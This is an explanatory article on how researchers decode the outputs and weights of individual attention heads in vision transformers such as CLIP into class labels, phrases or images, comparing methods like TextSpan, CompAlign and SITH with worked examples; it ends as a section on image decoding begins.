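# Evaluating decoding methods for attention heads in vision transformers

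## What an attention head adds to a vision transformer's output

A vision transformer is a neural network that turns an image into a vector, a list of numbers that other software can use to classify, search or caption the image. Much of the computation happens in small parallel units called attention heads. A large model has several hundred of them. Each head also outputs a vector, which people can't read directly, so a decoding method translates that output, or the head's weights, into a class label, a list of phrases or a generated picture.

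In a typical example, Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025, *Decoding Vision Transformers*) passed photographs through CLIP ViT-bigG/14, which has 48 layers of 16 heads each, and used an image generator to turn the contributions of single heads into pictures. The picture for head 4 of layer 36 (L36H4) resembled the original photograph. Whether L36H4 represents what the picture shows depends on what "represents" means, and the word has at least four meanings in this literature. Telling them apart requires knowing what a head computes and how its output reaches the end of the network.

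### From patches to a sum of vectors

The model first cuts the image into square patches; CLIP ViT-L/14, a smaller model related to the one above, uses 256 of them. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, called a token, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The model also uses a class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch. It starts from the same learned values for every image, and its final vector represents the whole image.

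The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. ViT-L/14 has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each, or 384 heads in all. In each layer, the attention heads move information between tokens, then an MLP, a small feed-forward network, transforms each token separately. Both stages add their results to the existing token instead of overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out the consequences of this for language models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and call the running total the residual stream.

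Since every stage adds, the final class token is a sum, and Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, write the representation of an image $I$ accordingly:

$$M(I) = P z_0 + \sum_{l}\sum_{h} P a^{l,h} + \sum_{l} P m^{l}$$

Here $z_0$ is the initial class token, $a^{l,h}$ is the vector that head $h$ of layer $l$ adds to the class token, $m^l$ is the vector that the layer's MLP adds, and $P$ is a matrix that projects these vectors into the model's output space. The term $P a^{l,h}$ is the head contribution. Standard descriptions of the transformer do not show it, because they present attention as concatenating the outputs of all the heads and multiplying by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to splitting the matrix into one block per head and letting each head add its own vector.

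The head's vector has a structure of its own:

$$a^{l,h} = \sum_{i=0}^{N} \alpha_i \, W_{VO} \, z_i$$

The $z_i$ are the token vectors input to the layer, where $z_0$ is the class token. The attention weights $\alpha_i$ are positive and sum to one, and the head computes them for each image by comparing the class token with every token. The value-output matrix $W_{VO}$ is fixed after training and converts a token's vector into the vector that the head writes. In ViT-L/14 this matrix is 1,024 × 1,024 but has a rank of only 64, so each head can write only within a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream.

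### CLIP's shared space

CLIP consists of an image encoder, often a vision transformer, and a text encoder, trained to place images near their matching captions in a shared embedding space. Cosine similarity measures how near two vectors are by dividing their dot product by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In zero-shot classification, one encodes a caption for every class, such as "An image of a Chihuahua", and picks the caption with the highest similarity to the photograph. The accuracies quoted below are for zero-shot classification on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

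Because a dot product distributes over a sum, the dot product of a caption with the whole image representation equals the sum of its dot products with the individual contributions. Each head therefore has a definite share in the image's score for that caption. Cosine similarity divides every head's share by the same lengths, so the relative shares don't change. These shares make it possible to label heads with text. Vision transformers without a text encoder need an additional translation step.

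### Folding in layer normalization

The sum above omits the layer normalization that many CLIP implementations apply to the class token before the final projection. This operation subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the token's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies by a learned vector $\gamma$ and adds a learned vector $\beta$. Only the division makes it hard to separate the contributions, because $\sigma$ depends on all of them together.

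Gandelsman and colleagues run the model on the image, record $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and then treat both as constants. They fold the factor $\gamma/\sigma$ into the projection matrix $P$ and divide the remaining offset, $\beta - \mu\gamma/\sigma$, equally among all the terms for each head and token. The sum is then exact again for that image, but the equal division is a convention. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, instead adjust each head's output weights in advance so that no head writes the component that the mean subtraction would delete. The total is the same, but the vectors for individual heads can differ, so per-head numbers from two codebases may not be comparable.

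A more serious problem with treating $\sigma$ as a constant is that the sum describes the image as the model processed it, but does not predict what happens when a head is removed. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) explains that a change in one component changes $\sigma$, which rescales the contributions of all the others. Suppose one head writes (3, −3) and another writes (1, −1). The total is (4, −4), $\sigma$ is 4, and the normalized vector is (1, −1), a quarter of which is attributed to the second head. Removing that head changes the total to (3, −3) and $\sigma$ to 3, so the normalized vector is still (1, −1).

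Real contributions rarely align so exactly, but the discrepancy can still be large. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared the two calculations for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, a language model. On average, the constant-$\sigma$ estimate differed from the recomputed effect by 49% of the effect's typical size. That percentage does not transfer directly to CLIP, because $\sigma$ changes only a vector's length and its balance with the fixed offset $\beta$, and cosine similarity ignores length. It is still a reason to be wary of head scores reported to three decimal places.

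### Direct and indirect effects

A head's direct effect on the output is the change made by the vector it adds, with later components held fixed. Its indirect effect is the change it causes by altering what later components compute.

In a toy model with two heads and no layer normalization, the residual stream has two coordinates. The first is the image's score for the caption "striped" and the second is its score for "zebra". The class token starts at (0, 0). Head A, in an early layer, detects stripes in the patches and adds (2, 0) to the class token. Head B, in a later layer, attends to the class token itself and adds half of the first coordinate to the second, a contribution of (0, 1). The final vector is (2, 1).

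| Intervention | Final vector | "Striped" score | "Zebra" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Remove A's vector, hold B fixed | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Remove A's vector, let B recompute | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Head A has a direct effect of 2 on "striped" and 0 on "zebra", and an indirect effect of 1 on "zebra". Decoding A's head contribution would correctly return "striped" but would not show that the "zebra" score depends entirely on A. In a real network, the full effect of removing a head can also be smaller than its direct effect, because later components sometimes compensate for the missing head. Both indirect effects and compensation could easily occur in the eleven or so layers above L36H4.

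The removals in the table are a form of ablation called zero-ablation, which replaces a component's output with zero. Mean-ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a dataset. If head A writes (0.5, 0) on the average image, mean-ablating its direct effect leaves (0.5, 1), and the "striped" score falls by 1.5 instead of 2. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026) explains that mean-ablation removes only what a head adds in response to the particular image and leaves its typical output in place.

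Mean-ablation usually disturbs the model less than zero-ablation. Zero-ablation can shift the residual stream well outside its normal range, and Rushing and Nanda (2024) caution in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that it may strongly change the stream's length and therefore the normalization. However, the results of mean-ablation depend on the choice of dataset, and it cannot detect anything a head writes identically on every image. Either kind of ablation can target the direct effect alone or the total effect, and a published ablation is hard to interpret without knowing which was chosen.

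### Four meanings of "what the head does"

The formula for a head's output contains attention weights, a matrix and token vectors, and people have used "what the head does" to mean different parts of it.

The weights $\alpha_i$ alone determine where the head attends. Laid over the image as a heatmap, they form an attention map, probably the most familiar picture of a transformer's internals. The map shows which tokens the head draws on but not what it takes from them. Elhage and colleagues describe the two as completely separable. If the value-output matrix were swapped and the attention weights kept, the head would have an identical map but could write something unrelated. The map can also mislead about which patches contribute most, because a patch's contribution depends on the length of its transformed vector as well as its weight. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) made this point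 for language models and proposed measuring the length of the weighted, transformed vector instead. For example, a patch with weight 0.9 and a transformed vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09, while a patch with weight 0.1 and a transformed vector of length 5 adds one of length 0.5.

In the upper layers, the token at a given position no longer represents only that patch, because earlier heads have mixed in information from elsewhere. A bright spot on the map may therefore mark where the model has stored information about a different part of the image.

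Experimental results are consistent with the algebra. Jain and Wallace found in 2019 that drastically different attention distributions could produce identical predictions, according to the review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026). In vision, Gandelsman and colleagues compared methods of outlining objects in 4,276 ImageNet images. Raw attention had a mean overlap of 43.8% with the true outlines, while a map of how much each token contributed in the direction of the class caption had 54.5%. The gap is only suggestive, because the second map had the advantage of using the class name and outlining an object is not the same as explaining a model. Recent authors who use attention maps tend to claim little for them. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends treating them as qualitative visualizations. In *Matched-Learning-Rate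 Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*, Xia (2026) uses them to describe how fine-tuning changes a model but does not treat them as causal explanations.

The head contribution for an image is what the head adds to the output on that image, combining the attention weights, the head's matrix and the image's tokens. The picture for L36H4 is an example. It concerns one photograph, and the same head might not produce anything similar for another.

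The largest part of a head's output may not be the part that varies across images. Suppose a head writes (5, 0.2) on indoor photographs and (5, −0.2) on outdoor ones. The first coordinate will dominate a decoding of any single output, but it cannot distinguish the images because it is always the same. A method that measures variation will find the second coordinate and may label the head "indoor or outdoor". Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader who does not know which one a paper is giving could easily think they contradict each other.

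Finally, it is possible to find what a head could write from its weights alone, without running any images. Gentile and colleagues factor the value-output matrix into pairs of directions, one that the head reads from and one that it writes to, and each pair has a number for the strength of the link. The last four layers of ViT-L/14 contain 4,096 such pairs. They note that how much of a writing direction reaches the residual stream also depends on how well the incoming tokens match the reading direction, and on the attention weights. A head may therefore have a strong "snow" direction that it almost never uses on a given dataset.

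### Which heads carry the direct effect

Decoding a head matters little if the head hardly affects the output. Gandelsman and colleagues measured this effect in 2023 for three OpenCLIP models, which are open reproductions of CLIP. They first replaced the direct effects of all the MLPs at once with their averages over the ImageNet validation set. Accuracy fell from 75.25% to 74.12% in ViT-L/14, from 77.95% to 76.30% in ViT-H/14, and from 70.22% to 67.04% in the smaller ViT-B/16. They then did the same to the attention layers, working from the bottom of the network up. Accuracy barely changed until they reached the last four attention layers, then dropped sharply.

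Because of this result, much later work decodes only the heads of the last four layers. The MLPs and early layers may still matter, since the ablation changed only the vectors they add directly to the output and left intact everything they pass to later heads. In the toy model's terms, the early layers may contain many heads like A that matter mainly for "zebra".

The pattern also does not hold for all vision transformers. In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) mean-ablated direct contributions in the opposite order, from the last layer downwards, in six models. Accuracy quickly fell to zero in CLIP and DINOv2, which were not trained on ImageNet alone. In the four models trained on ImageNet (DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT), it declined gradually and reached zero only after more than half the layers had been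 ablated. MaxViT lost very little accuracy when its last four layers were ablated. Balasubramanian et al. infer that ImageNet-trained models store useful features redundantly across layers. The training objective does not seem to explain the difference, since DINO was trained without labels and still behaved like the supervised models. Decoding only the last four layers of an ImageNet-trained model would therefore miss much of what reaches the output directly.

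Neither study included ViT-bigG/14. If its direct effects are as concentrated in the last layers as those of the smaller OpenCLIP models, then L36H4, which is a quarter of the way down from the top, adds little directly to the output, even if its picture closely resembles the photograph.

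## Decoding heads into class labels and text

To describe a head in words, a decoding method needs a set of named directions and a rule for choosing among them. In CLIP, any phrase can provide a named direction, because the text encoder maps it to a vector in the same space as the head contributions. An ordinary image classifier has named directions only for the classes it learned. The main methods differ in where they get the names and in whether they start from a head's outputs on particular images or from the outputs its weights make possible.

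| Method | Starts from | Returns | Works on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-space projection | One vector, or a head's weights | A score for every trained class | Image classifiers |
| TextSpan | A head's contributions over many images, and a text pool | An ordered list of phrases for the head | CLIP |
| CompAlign | The contributions of all components over many images | The same contributions, carried into CLIP's space | Vision transformers without a text encoder |
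| SITH | A head's value-output matrix, and a text pool | A short weighted list of phrases for each writing direction | CLIP |

### Projecting onto the classifier's own classes

An image classifier ends in a matrix $E$ with one learned vector per class. The model takes the dot product of the final class token with each of these vectors, and the class with the highest score becomes the prediction. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, apply the same matrix to vectors from earlier in the network:

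$$s = E x$$

Here $x$ is any vector from the residual stream and $s$ is a list of scores, one per class. Sorting the scores gives the decoding. Researchers had already used this operation on language models, where it is called the logit lens and uses the matrix that normally converts the model's final vector into scores for the next word.

The assumptions behind the projection depend on the choice of $x$. If $x$ is the vector that a head adds to the class token, projecting it and accounting for the final layer normalization gives the head's direct share of each class score without further assumptions. Vilas and colleagues mostly projected the image tokens instead. The classifier never multiplies those by $E$, so reading classes from them assumes that they use the same coordinates as the final class token.

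The assumption held well near the end of the network. In the last block of ViT-B/32, a model with 12 blocks and large patches, the correct class ranked first for 60.73% of image tokens. When Vilas and colleagues cut the attention between image tokens, that figure fell to 0.12%, so the tokens get their class information from each other. They scored each token from about 0, when the correct class ranked last, to 1, when it ranked first. The average score rose with depth in all seven models they tested. A meaningless list of classes from a token in an early block may therefore show only that the token is not yet in the classifier's coordinates.

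They also found that the correct class ranked first for at least one token in more images than the model classified correctly. This comparison favors the tokens, because each image has dozens of them and the correct class has to rank first for only one.

The projection also works on weights. A head's output is a weighted sum of the rows in its block of the output matrix, so multiplying each row by $E$ shows which classes that row promotes, without any images. Vilas and colleagues did not decode the input patterns that cause the head to use a given row. Image patches have no names, so one cannot put these patterns into words as one can in a language model, where input and output share a vocabulary.

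The method applies to any vision transformer with a trained classification layer. The seven models included one trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and one that averages its image tokens instead of using a class token. The method's weakness is that it can describe a head only with class names. Suppose a head detects stripes and writes (2, 0), while the class vectors are (1, 1) for zebra, (1, −1) for tiger and (−1, 0) for swan. Zebra and tiger both score 2 and swan scores −2. The decoding "zebra, tiger" is correct, because the head raises both scores, but no class is named "striped", so the reader has to guess that the head detects stripes.

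Interpreting real output requires the same guesswork. Balasubramanian and colleagues used the class vectors of DeiT, one of the ImageNet classifiers from their ablation study, to label a randomly chosen component of the model. The list began with "wardrobe", "medicine cabinet" and "window shade", and also contained "barbershop" and "library". The component might respond to furniture, indoor scenes or rectangular shapes with straight edges, and a list of ImageNet classes isn't enough to tell which.

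### TextSpan

CLIP removes the restriction to trained classes because any phrase can serve as a named direction. But there are too many phrases, and many mean nearly the same thing, so ranking them by similarity to a head's output could return "red", "crimson" and "scarlet" and miss everything else the head does.

Gandelsman and colleagues designed TextSpan to find a small set of phrases that together cover a head's output. The target is the variation across images. If $c_1, \dots, c_K$ are the head's contributions on $K$ images and $c_{\text{avg}}$ is their average, a set of phrases $\mathcal{T}$ explains the variance

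$$V(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\lVert \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}(c_k - c_{\text{avg}})\right\rVert^2$$

where $\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}$ keeps only the part of a vector that some combination of the phrases can produce. Principal component analysis solves a similar problem exactly, but its directions are free to point anywhere and so have no names. Once the directions have to come from a list of phrases, no formula gives the best set, and TextSpan builds one greedily:

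1. Run the model on many images and collect the head's contributions. Encode every phrase in the text pool.
2. Take the dot product of every phrase with every contribution, and compute the variance of each phrase's scores over the images.
3. Add the phrase with the largest variance to the list.
4. Subtract from every contribution, and from every remaining phrase, its component along the chosen phrase.
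5. Repeat from step 2 until the list has the desired length.

Before the first round, TextSpan also trims each phrase vector to the part that lies within the space of the head's contributions. This doesn't affect the first scores, because the discarded part has a dot product of zero with every contribution. The trimming ensures that step 4 subtracts a direction within that space. The contributions of a ViT-L/14 head lie within 64 dimensions, so nothing is left to subtract after roughly 64 rounds. Gandelsman and colleagues tried lists of 10 to 60 phrases.

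A two-dimensional example illustrates the subtraction. On four images, a head writes (2, 1), (−2, 1), (2, −1) and (−2, −1). The pool contains "red" at (1, 0), "crimson" at (0.9, 0.44) and "striped" at (0, 1).

| Phrase | Scores in round 1 | Variance in round 1 | Variance in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 2, −2, 2, −2 | 4 | chosen |
| crimson | 2.24, −1.36, 1.36, −2.24 | 3.43 | 0.19 |
| striped | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1 | 1 |

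"Red" scores highest in the first round, with "crimson" slightly lower. Subtracting the red component leaves contributions of (0, 1), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, −1), and reduces "crimson" to (0, 0.44). In the second round "striped" scores 1 and "crimson" scores 0.19, so the list is "red, striped".

Once the list contains "red", adding either "striped" or "crimson" spans the plane, so both pairs explain the full variance of 5. TextSpan picks "striped" only because it doesn't rescale phrases after the subtraction. The remainder of "crimson" points in the same direction as that of "striped" but is less than half as long. An implementation that normalizes the phrases in every round will produce a tie here, and may produce different labels on a real head.

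TextSpan drops near-synonyms, so a good list tends to read as a set of contrasts. For head 7 of layer 22 in ViT-L/14, the top phrase is "Serene winter wonderland", followed by "Blossoming springtime blooms", "Crisp autumn leaves" and "A photo taken in the summer". The role name, "seasons", comes from a person reading the list, not from the algorithm, as do the names that Gandelsman and colleagues print above their own examples. Head numbers also need checking, because the list that begins "Artwork with pointillism technique" appears under L23H12 in the paper's main text and under L22H0 in its appendix.

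The labels depend on the images. Without the two photographs with negative red scores, the same head in the example would write (2, 1) and (2, −1), "red" would have a variance of 0, and the list would start with "striped". The labels won't reveal that a head tracks a property if that property is the same in every photograph.

Variance also doesn't depend on sign, so a head that wrote towards "red" for every red object could produce the same list as one that wrote away from it. Telling them apart requires checking which images have high scores. Labels further down the list also need more caution, because each represents only what remained of the phrase's embedding after several subtractions. By the fifth round, "A laptop" may match the head only through a component that has little to do with laptops.

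TextSpan works on any CLIP model with a vision transformer. Its selection rule also works on other models, and running it on class vectors instead of phrases produced the DeiT list above. *Head Pursuit* (2025) extends the approach to models that generate text. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) identifies *Head Pursuit*'s algorithm as simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, a signal-processing method that approximates many signals at once with a few shared elements from a dictionary. Matching pursuit makes the same choices as TextSpan if one centres the contributions on their average and ranks phrases by the sum of their squared scores.

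### CompAlign

TextSpan cannot directly label a head of DINO or Swin with free text, because these models have no text encoder and their vectors are not in CLIP's space. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore first map the vectors into that space.

The method first splits the model's final representation $z$ into contributions $c_i$ from its heads and MLPs. This sum is easy to write down for a plain vision transformer. Swin and MaxViT restrict attention to windows or grids and merge patches between layers, so each would need its own derivation. A procedure called RepDecompose automates this by tracing the recorded computation backwards from $z$. It splits the output of each linear operation that sums terms into those terms and stops at the first non-linear operation on each path, so it collects only direct contributions.

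CompAlign then learns a separate linear map $f_i$ for each component, so that the translated contributions add up to CLIP's representation of the same image, $z_{\text{CLIP}}$. It minimizes

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \cos\left(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\; z_{\text{CLIP}}\right)\right] + \lambda \sum_i \left\lVert f_i^{\top} f_i - I \right\rVert_F$$

The first term measures how far the translated sum's direction is from that of CLIP's vector, averaged over the training images. The second term penalizes maps that are not orthogonal, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. An orthogonal map can rotate or reflect vectors but preserves all lengths and angles. Training uses ImageNet photographs without their labels because CLIP's image encoder provides the target.

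Without the penalty, the map could change what a head appears to do. The head in the TextSpan example has variances of 4 along "red" and 1 along "striped". A map that triples the "striped" coordinate turns (2, 1) into (2, 3) and raises the variance along "striped" to 9. TextSpan would then list "striped" first, although the head has not changed.

Balasubramanian and colleagues derive orthogonality from two requirements. Within one component, if a vector $u$ is no longer than a vector $v$, then $f_i(u)$ must be no longer than $f_i(v)$. Across components, $f_i(u)$ must also be no longer than $f_j(v)$, so that a weak feature in one head can't end up longer than a strong feature in another. If $u$ and $v$ have equal length, the requirements apply in both directions, so the mapped vectors must also have equal length. All the maps therefore scale every vector by the same factor, or equivalently,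 $f_i^{\top} f_i = kI$ for a single constant $k$. The loss fixes $k$ at 1, which doesn't affect the cosine because it is independent of overall scale.

The trained maps are only nearly orthogonal because the loss balances the orthogonality penalty against the fit. If CLIP's space has fewer dimensions than the model's, every linear map from the model's space to CLIP's sends some directions to zero, so none can meet the orthogonality condition exactly.

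A deeper uncertainty is that the target constrains only the sum of the translated head outputs, and CLIP provides no correct translation for any single DINO head. If two heads always wrote identical vectors, swapping their maps would exchange their labels without changing the loss. Real heads are not identical, but heads with correlated outputs leave the same kind of ambiguity. The translation also ends in CLIP's space, so it cannot express a feature that DINO represents and CLIP doesn't.

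After the translation, one can run TextSpan or compare the contributions with any phrase. For the DeiT component decoded as "wardrobe" and "medicine cabinet" with DeiT's own class vectors, TextSpan on the translated contributions returned "filing cabinet", "snorkel", "bakery" and "bathtub", and further down "red wolf" and "gyromitra", a mushroom. The two top-ten lists share three classes: bathtub, dining table and shoji screen. "Snorkel" and "red wolf" might be translation errors, but they might also be correct. TextSpan ignores sign, so a component that separates indoor furniture from everything else could vary strongly along the "red wolf" direction by writing in the opposite direction.

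Balasubramanian and colleagues trained maps for DeiT, DINO, DINOv2, Swin and MaxViT. Each model needs its own maps for the late components (65 in DeiT and 156 in MaxViT), plus one map for everything earlier.

### SITH

Gentile and colleagues remove the images from the other end of the process. Their method, SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), puts into words the reading and writing directions of a head's value-output matrix. They come from a singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

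$$W_{VO} = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \sigma_j\, v_j u_j^{\top}$$

Each part takes the amount of $u_j$ in a token, multiplies it by the strength $\sigma_j$, and writes that much of $v_j$. The $u_j$ are orthogonal unit vectors, as are the $v_j$. In ViT-L/14, $r$ is 64. The decomposition uses only the trained weights, so it can't miss a direction because of gaps in a dataset.

SITH then passes each $v_j$ through the model's final normalization and projection, which maps it into CLIP's shared space, and searches for phrases that describe it. The nearest phrase alone is often a poor description. Gentile and colleagues give the example of a direction that represents a red apple when the pool contains only "red" and "apple", each of which is incomplete by itself. They therefore approximate the vector with a weighted sum of a few phrases, usually five, and allow only positive weights because a description that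 subtracts phrases would be hard to understand.

The algorithm, COMP (Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit), adds one phrase at a time. It keeps a residual $r$, the part of the vector that the current mix fails to reproduce, and a set $S$ of phrases chosen so far. Each candidate phrase $\gamma$ receives the score

$$\text{score}(\gamma) = \langle r, \gamma \rangle + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\langle \gamma, s\rangle$$

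The first term measures how well the phrase matches the residual. The second measures the phrase's average similarity to those already chosen, and is zero in the first round. After each choice, COMP recalculates the best non-negative amounts for all the chosen phrases and updates the residual.

The coherence term can change what the description means. With the same three phrases as before and a writing direction of (0.98, 0.2), "red" scores 0.98 and is chosen first, leaving a residual of (0, 0.2). With $\lambda = 0$, "striped" scores 0.2 in the second round and "crimson" 0.09, so the result is 0.98 red plus 0.2 striped. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the value that Gentile and colleagues use for their examples, "crimson" gains 0.27 for its similarity to "red". Its score rises to 0.36, above the 0.2 for "striped", and the result is 0.57 red plus 0.45 crimson. Both mixes reproduce the vector exactly,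 but a reader will take the first to mean "red with stripes" and the second to mean just "red".

COMP therefore favours the near-synonyms that TextSpan discards. Some of the coherence of a SITH list comes from the algorithm, so a coherent list is not in itself evidence that the direction represents a single idea. For the strongest writing direction of L22H7, the head that TextSpan described with four seasons, SITH returns "late december", "winterwear", "barren trees in winter", "winter buds" and "winter in valley". The two descriptions are compatible because TextSpan describes the whole head, while SITH describes one of its 64 directions. But the difference in variety between the lists also reflects how each algorithm picks its second phrase.

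#### The gap between images and text

CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space. Even a photograph and its perfect caption differ by an offset unrelated to their content, which distorts direct comparisons. To correct for this, SITH subtracts the average image embedding from each projected writing direction and the average phrase embedding from each phrase's embedding, then rescales the resulting vectors to length 1.

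Gentile and colleagues computed the average image embedding on CC12M, a collection of roughly 12 million captioned pictures. They describe SITH as data-free, which is accurate for the directions themselves, but translating the directions into words requires this average. SITH still depends on data much less than TextSpan does, because the average contains no information about any particular head.

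It is less clear whether the correction suits a writing direction. An image embedding contains the shared offset, so subtracting the average leaves the content. A writing direction is what a head adds to an embedding, and there is no obvious reason for it to contain the offset. If it does not, subtracting the average could introduce a component instead of removing one. The issue does not arise on the image side of TextSpan, because anything constant across images does not affect variance.

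#### Arbitrary signs and unstable directions

A singular value decomposition does not determine the sign of its vectors. Negating both $u_j$ and $v_j$ leaves their product unchanged, so a head that reads "indoors" and writes "furniture" also reads the opposite of "indoors" and writes the opposite of "furniture". When only positive amounts are allowed, $v_j$ and $-v_j$ get different descriptions. Gentile and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity when they compare a model before and after fine-tuning, and use the absolute value of the cosine there. COMP has no such step and starts from the vector with whatever sign the software returned, so it describes one of two equally valid halves.

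Decoding both signs and reporting both lists would be safer. The lists need not be mirror images, because the gap correction subtracts the same average from $v_j$ and from $-v_j$. Given some images, one can also check which sign the head uses more by measuring whether the tokens it attends to point along $u_j$ or against it.

On the project page of Gentile and colleagues, the strongest pair of L22H2 reads "hotel suite" and "room of house" and writes "outdoor concert" and "outdoor stalls". Taken literally, the head responds to indoor tokens by writing "outdoors". Flipping both signs is just as odd, since the head would then respond to non-indoor tokens by writing away from "outdoors". The head may actually do this, or it may be an artefact on the reading side, where SITH applies a projection that the model learned for its final output, not for the inputs of layer 22. Gentile and colleagues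 find that their mixes reproduce reading directions slightly less well than writing directions and suggest the same cause.

Directions can also be unstable. If two strengths $\sigma_j$ are equal, rotating the two writing directions within their plane, and the reading directions to match, gives an equally valid decomposition. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) could become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which would turn "red" and "striped" into two mixtures. If the strengths are close but not equal, a small change in the weights can have the same effect. Labels are therefore more reliable for directions whose strengths are well separated.

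SITH needs a model with a shared space for images and text. Gentile and colleagues developed it on the last four layers of ViT-L/14. They also ran it on ViT-B/32, ViT-H/14 and MobileCLIP-L/14, a CLIP model with a different architecture and training recipe. In each model, they found heads whose strongest directions share a theme, such as colours or locations.

### What the text pool rules out

TextSpan and SITH always return the best-matching phrases in the pool, even if none fits well. If the pool in the TextSpan example had contained only "crimson" and "striped", TextSpan would have labeled the head a crimson detector.

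Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for short, general image characteristics and gave it six examples to imitate. When they noticed patterns in the first results, they asked for more phrases of the same kind, such as other colours and letters, and ended with 3,498 phrases. The pool therefore contains many phrases for properties they had already noticed. The top five phrases for head L22H8 are five different letters of the alphabet, partly because the pool includes so many letters. One of the six examples in the prompt, "Wildlife in their natural habitat", is among the top five phrases for L21H15.

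A second pool contained 28,767 phrases that ChatGPT wrote for individual ImageNet classes. It preserved more of the model's accuracy than the first pool when the lists were short, but the two performed about equally with 60 phrases per head. Sixty phrases from almost any varied pool can span most of a 64-dimensional space. The choice of pool matters most for the first few phrases, which are the ones people read.

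Gentile and colleagues compared the TextSpan pool with three larger ones, including the word list from SpLiCE, an earlier method that describes CLIP embeddings as sparse mixes of words.

| Text pool | Phrases | Source | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextSpan | 3,498 | ChatGPT | Fine distinctions, unsafe content |
| SpLiCE | 15,000 | Frequent words and word pairs in web captions | Near-synonyms, unsafe content |
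| WordNet | 153,000 | A lexical database of English | Other languages |
| ConceptNet 5.5 | 1.35 million | A multilingual graph of general knowledge | Few, but many odd phrases |

Decoding can't name a concept that is missing from the phrase pool. The SpLiCE pool drops any phrase whose cosine similarity to another exceeds 0.9, so decoding with it can't distinguish "cherry red" from "scarlet red". The first two pools leave out sexual and violent terms. Gentile and colleagues found directions in CLIP that represent such content, and decoding them with a filtered pool would have produced harmless labels. Someone who audits a model for unsafe concepts needs an unfiltered pool.

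ConceptNet reproduced the singular vectors best with every selection method tested, but a larger pool of phrases also produces better matches by chance. If phrases pointed in random directions in a 768-dimensional space, the best match for a meaningless vector would have a cosine similarity of about 0.13 in a pool of 3,498 phrases and about 0.18 in a pool of 1.35 million. Real phrases cluster, which reduces the number of independent chances, but the larger pool still has an advantage. A similarity score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score that a random vector gets from the same pool.

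A phrase also does not always stand for its dictionary meaning. In ViT-H/14, SITH describes one direction of a colour head with "navy thing", "indigo paper", "sodalite" and "facebooks". The last presumably appears because the company's logo is blue. CLIP learned its text embeddings from captions and pictures, so a phrase can match a head because of how the images it usually accompanies look. The neighbouring phrases make that obvious here, but if "facebooks" had come first in a shorter list, a reader might have concluded that the head recognizes social media.

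### Heads without a clear role

Many of the lists suggest no clear role for the head. For L22H5 of ViT-L/14, TextSpan returned "Harmonious color scheme", "An image of cheeks", "Vibrant vitality", "Captivating scenes" and "Dramatic chiaroscuro photography". For L21H3, the list included "Precise timekeeping mechanism", "thrilling sports challenge" and a reference to Andorra. Gandelsman and colleagues offer three possible explanations: the head may not track any coherent property, the pool may lack phrases for the property it tracks, or the head may have a coherent role only in combination with others.

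A missing phrase is the easiest of these to investigate, because one can repeat the decoding with a much larger pool. If the new list is sensible, the original pool lacked the right phrases. If it isn't, the cause remains unclear, since the head may respond to something that has no short name, such as a particular arrangement of edges.

Cooperation between heads is harder to detect when heads are decoded one at a time. Suppose one head writes $(x, 1)$ on striped images and $(x, -1)$ on plain ones, where $x$ is 3 or −3 for reasons unrelated to stripes, and a second head writes $(-x, 1)$ on striped images and $(-x, -1)$ on plain ones. Each head has a variance of 9 along the irrelevant coordinate and 1 along "striped", so TextSpan will first pick a phrase for the irrelevant coordinate for both heads. When the heads are added, the irrelevant coordinate cancels, leaving $(0, 2)$ on striped images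 and $(0, -2)$ on plain ones.

Balasubramanian and colleagues report that in Swin and MaxViT, single components respond only weakly to any given feature, but together they represent it well. For this reason, and because ImageNet-trained models are redundant, they score each component's importance to each feature instead of assigning each component a role. A head can therefore rank high for several features or moderately for one. For these models, a ranking is probably more informative than a single label.

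The hardest explanation to establish is that a head tracks nothing coherent, because this requires ruling out the other two. A head that does several distinct things can also look incoherent when all its output is combined in one list. SITH might then find a clear theme in each of the head's stronger writing directions. A muddled list may also come from a head that matters mainly through its indirect effects, which none of these methods decodes.

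## Decoding heads into images

Takatsuki and colleagues argue for decoding heads into images because visual representations contain far more than class labels can express. An image can show a property that has no short name, even if nobody thought to look for it. The alternative is to train a separate classifier for each property of interest, but it's unclear which properties to choose, or how many.

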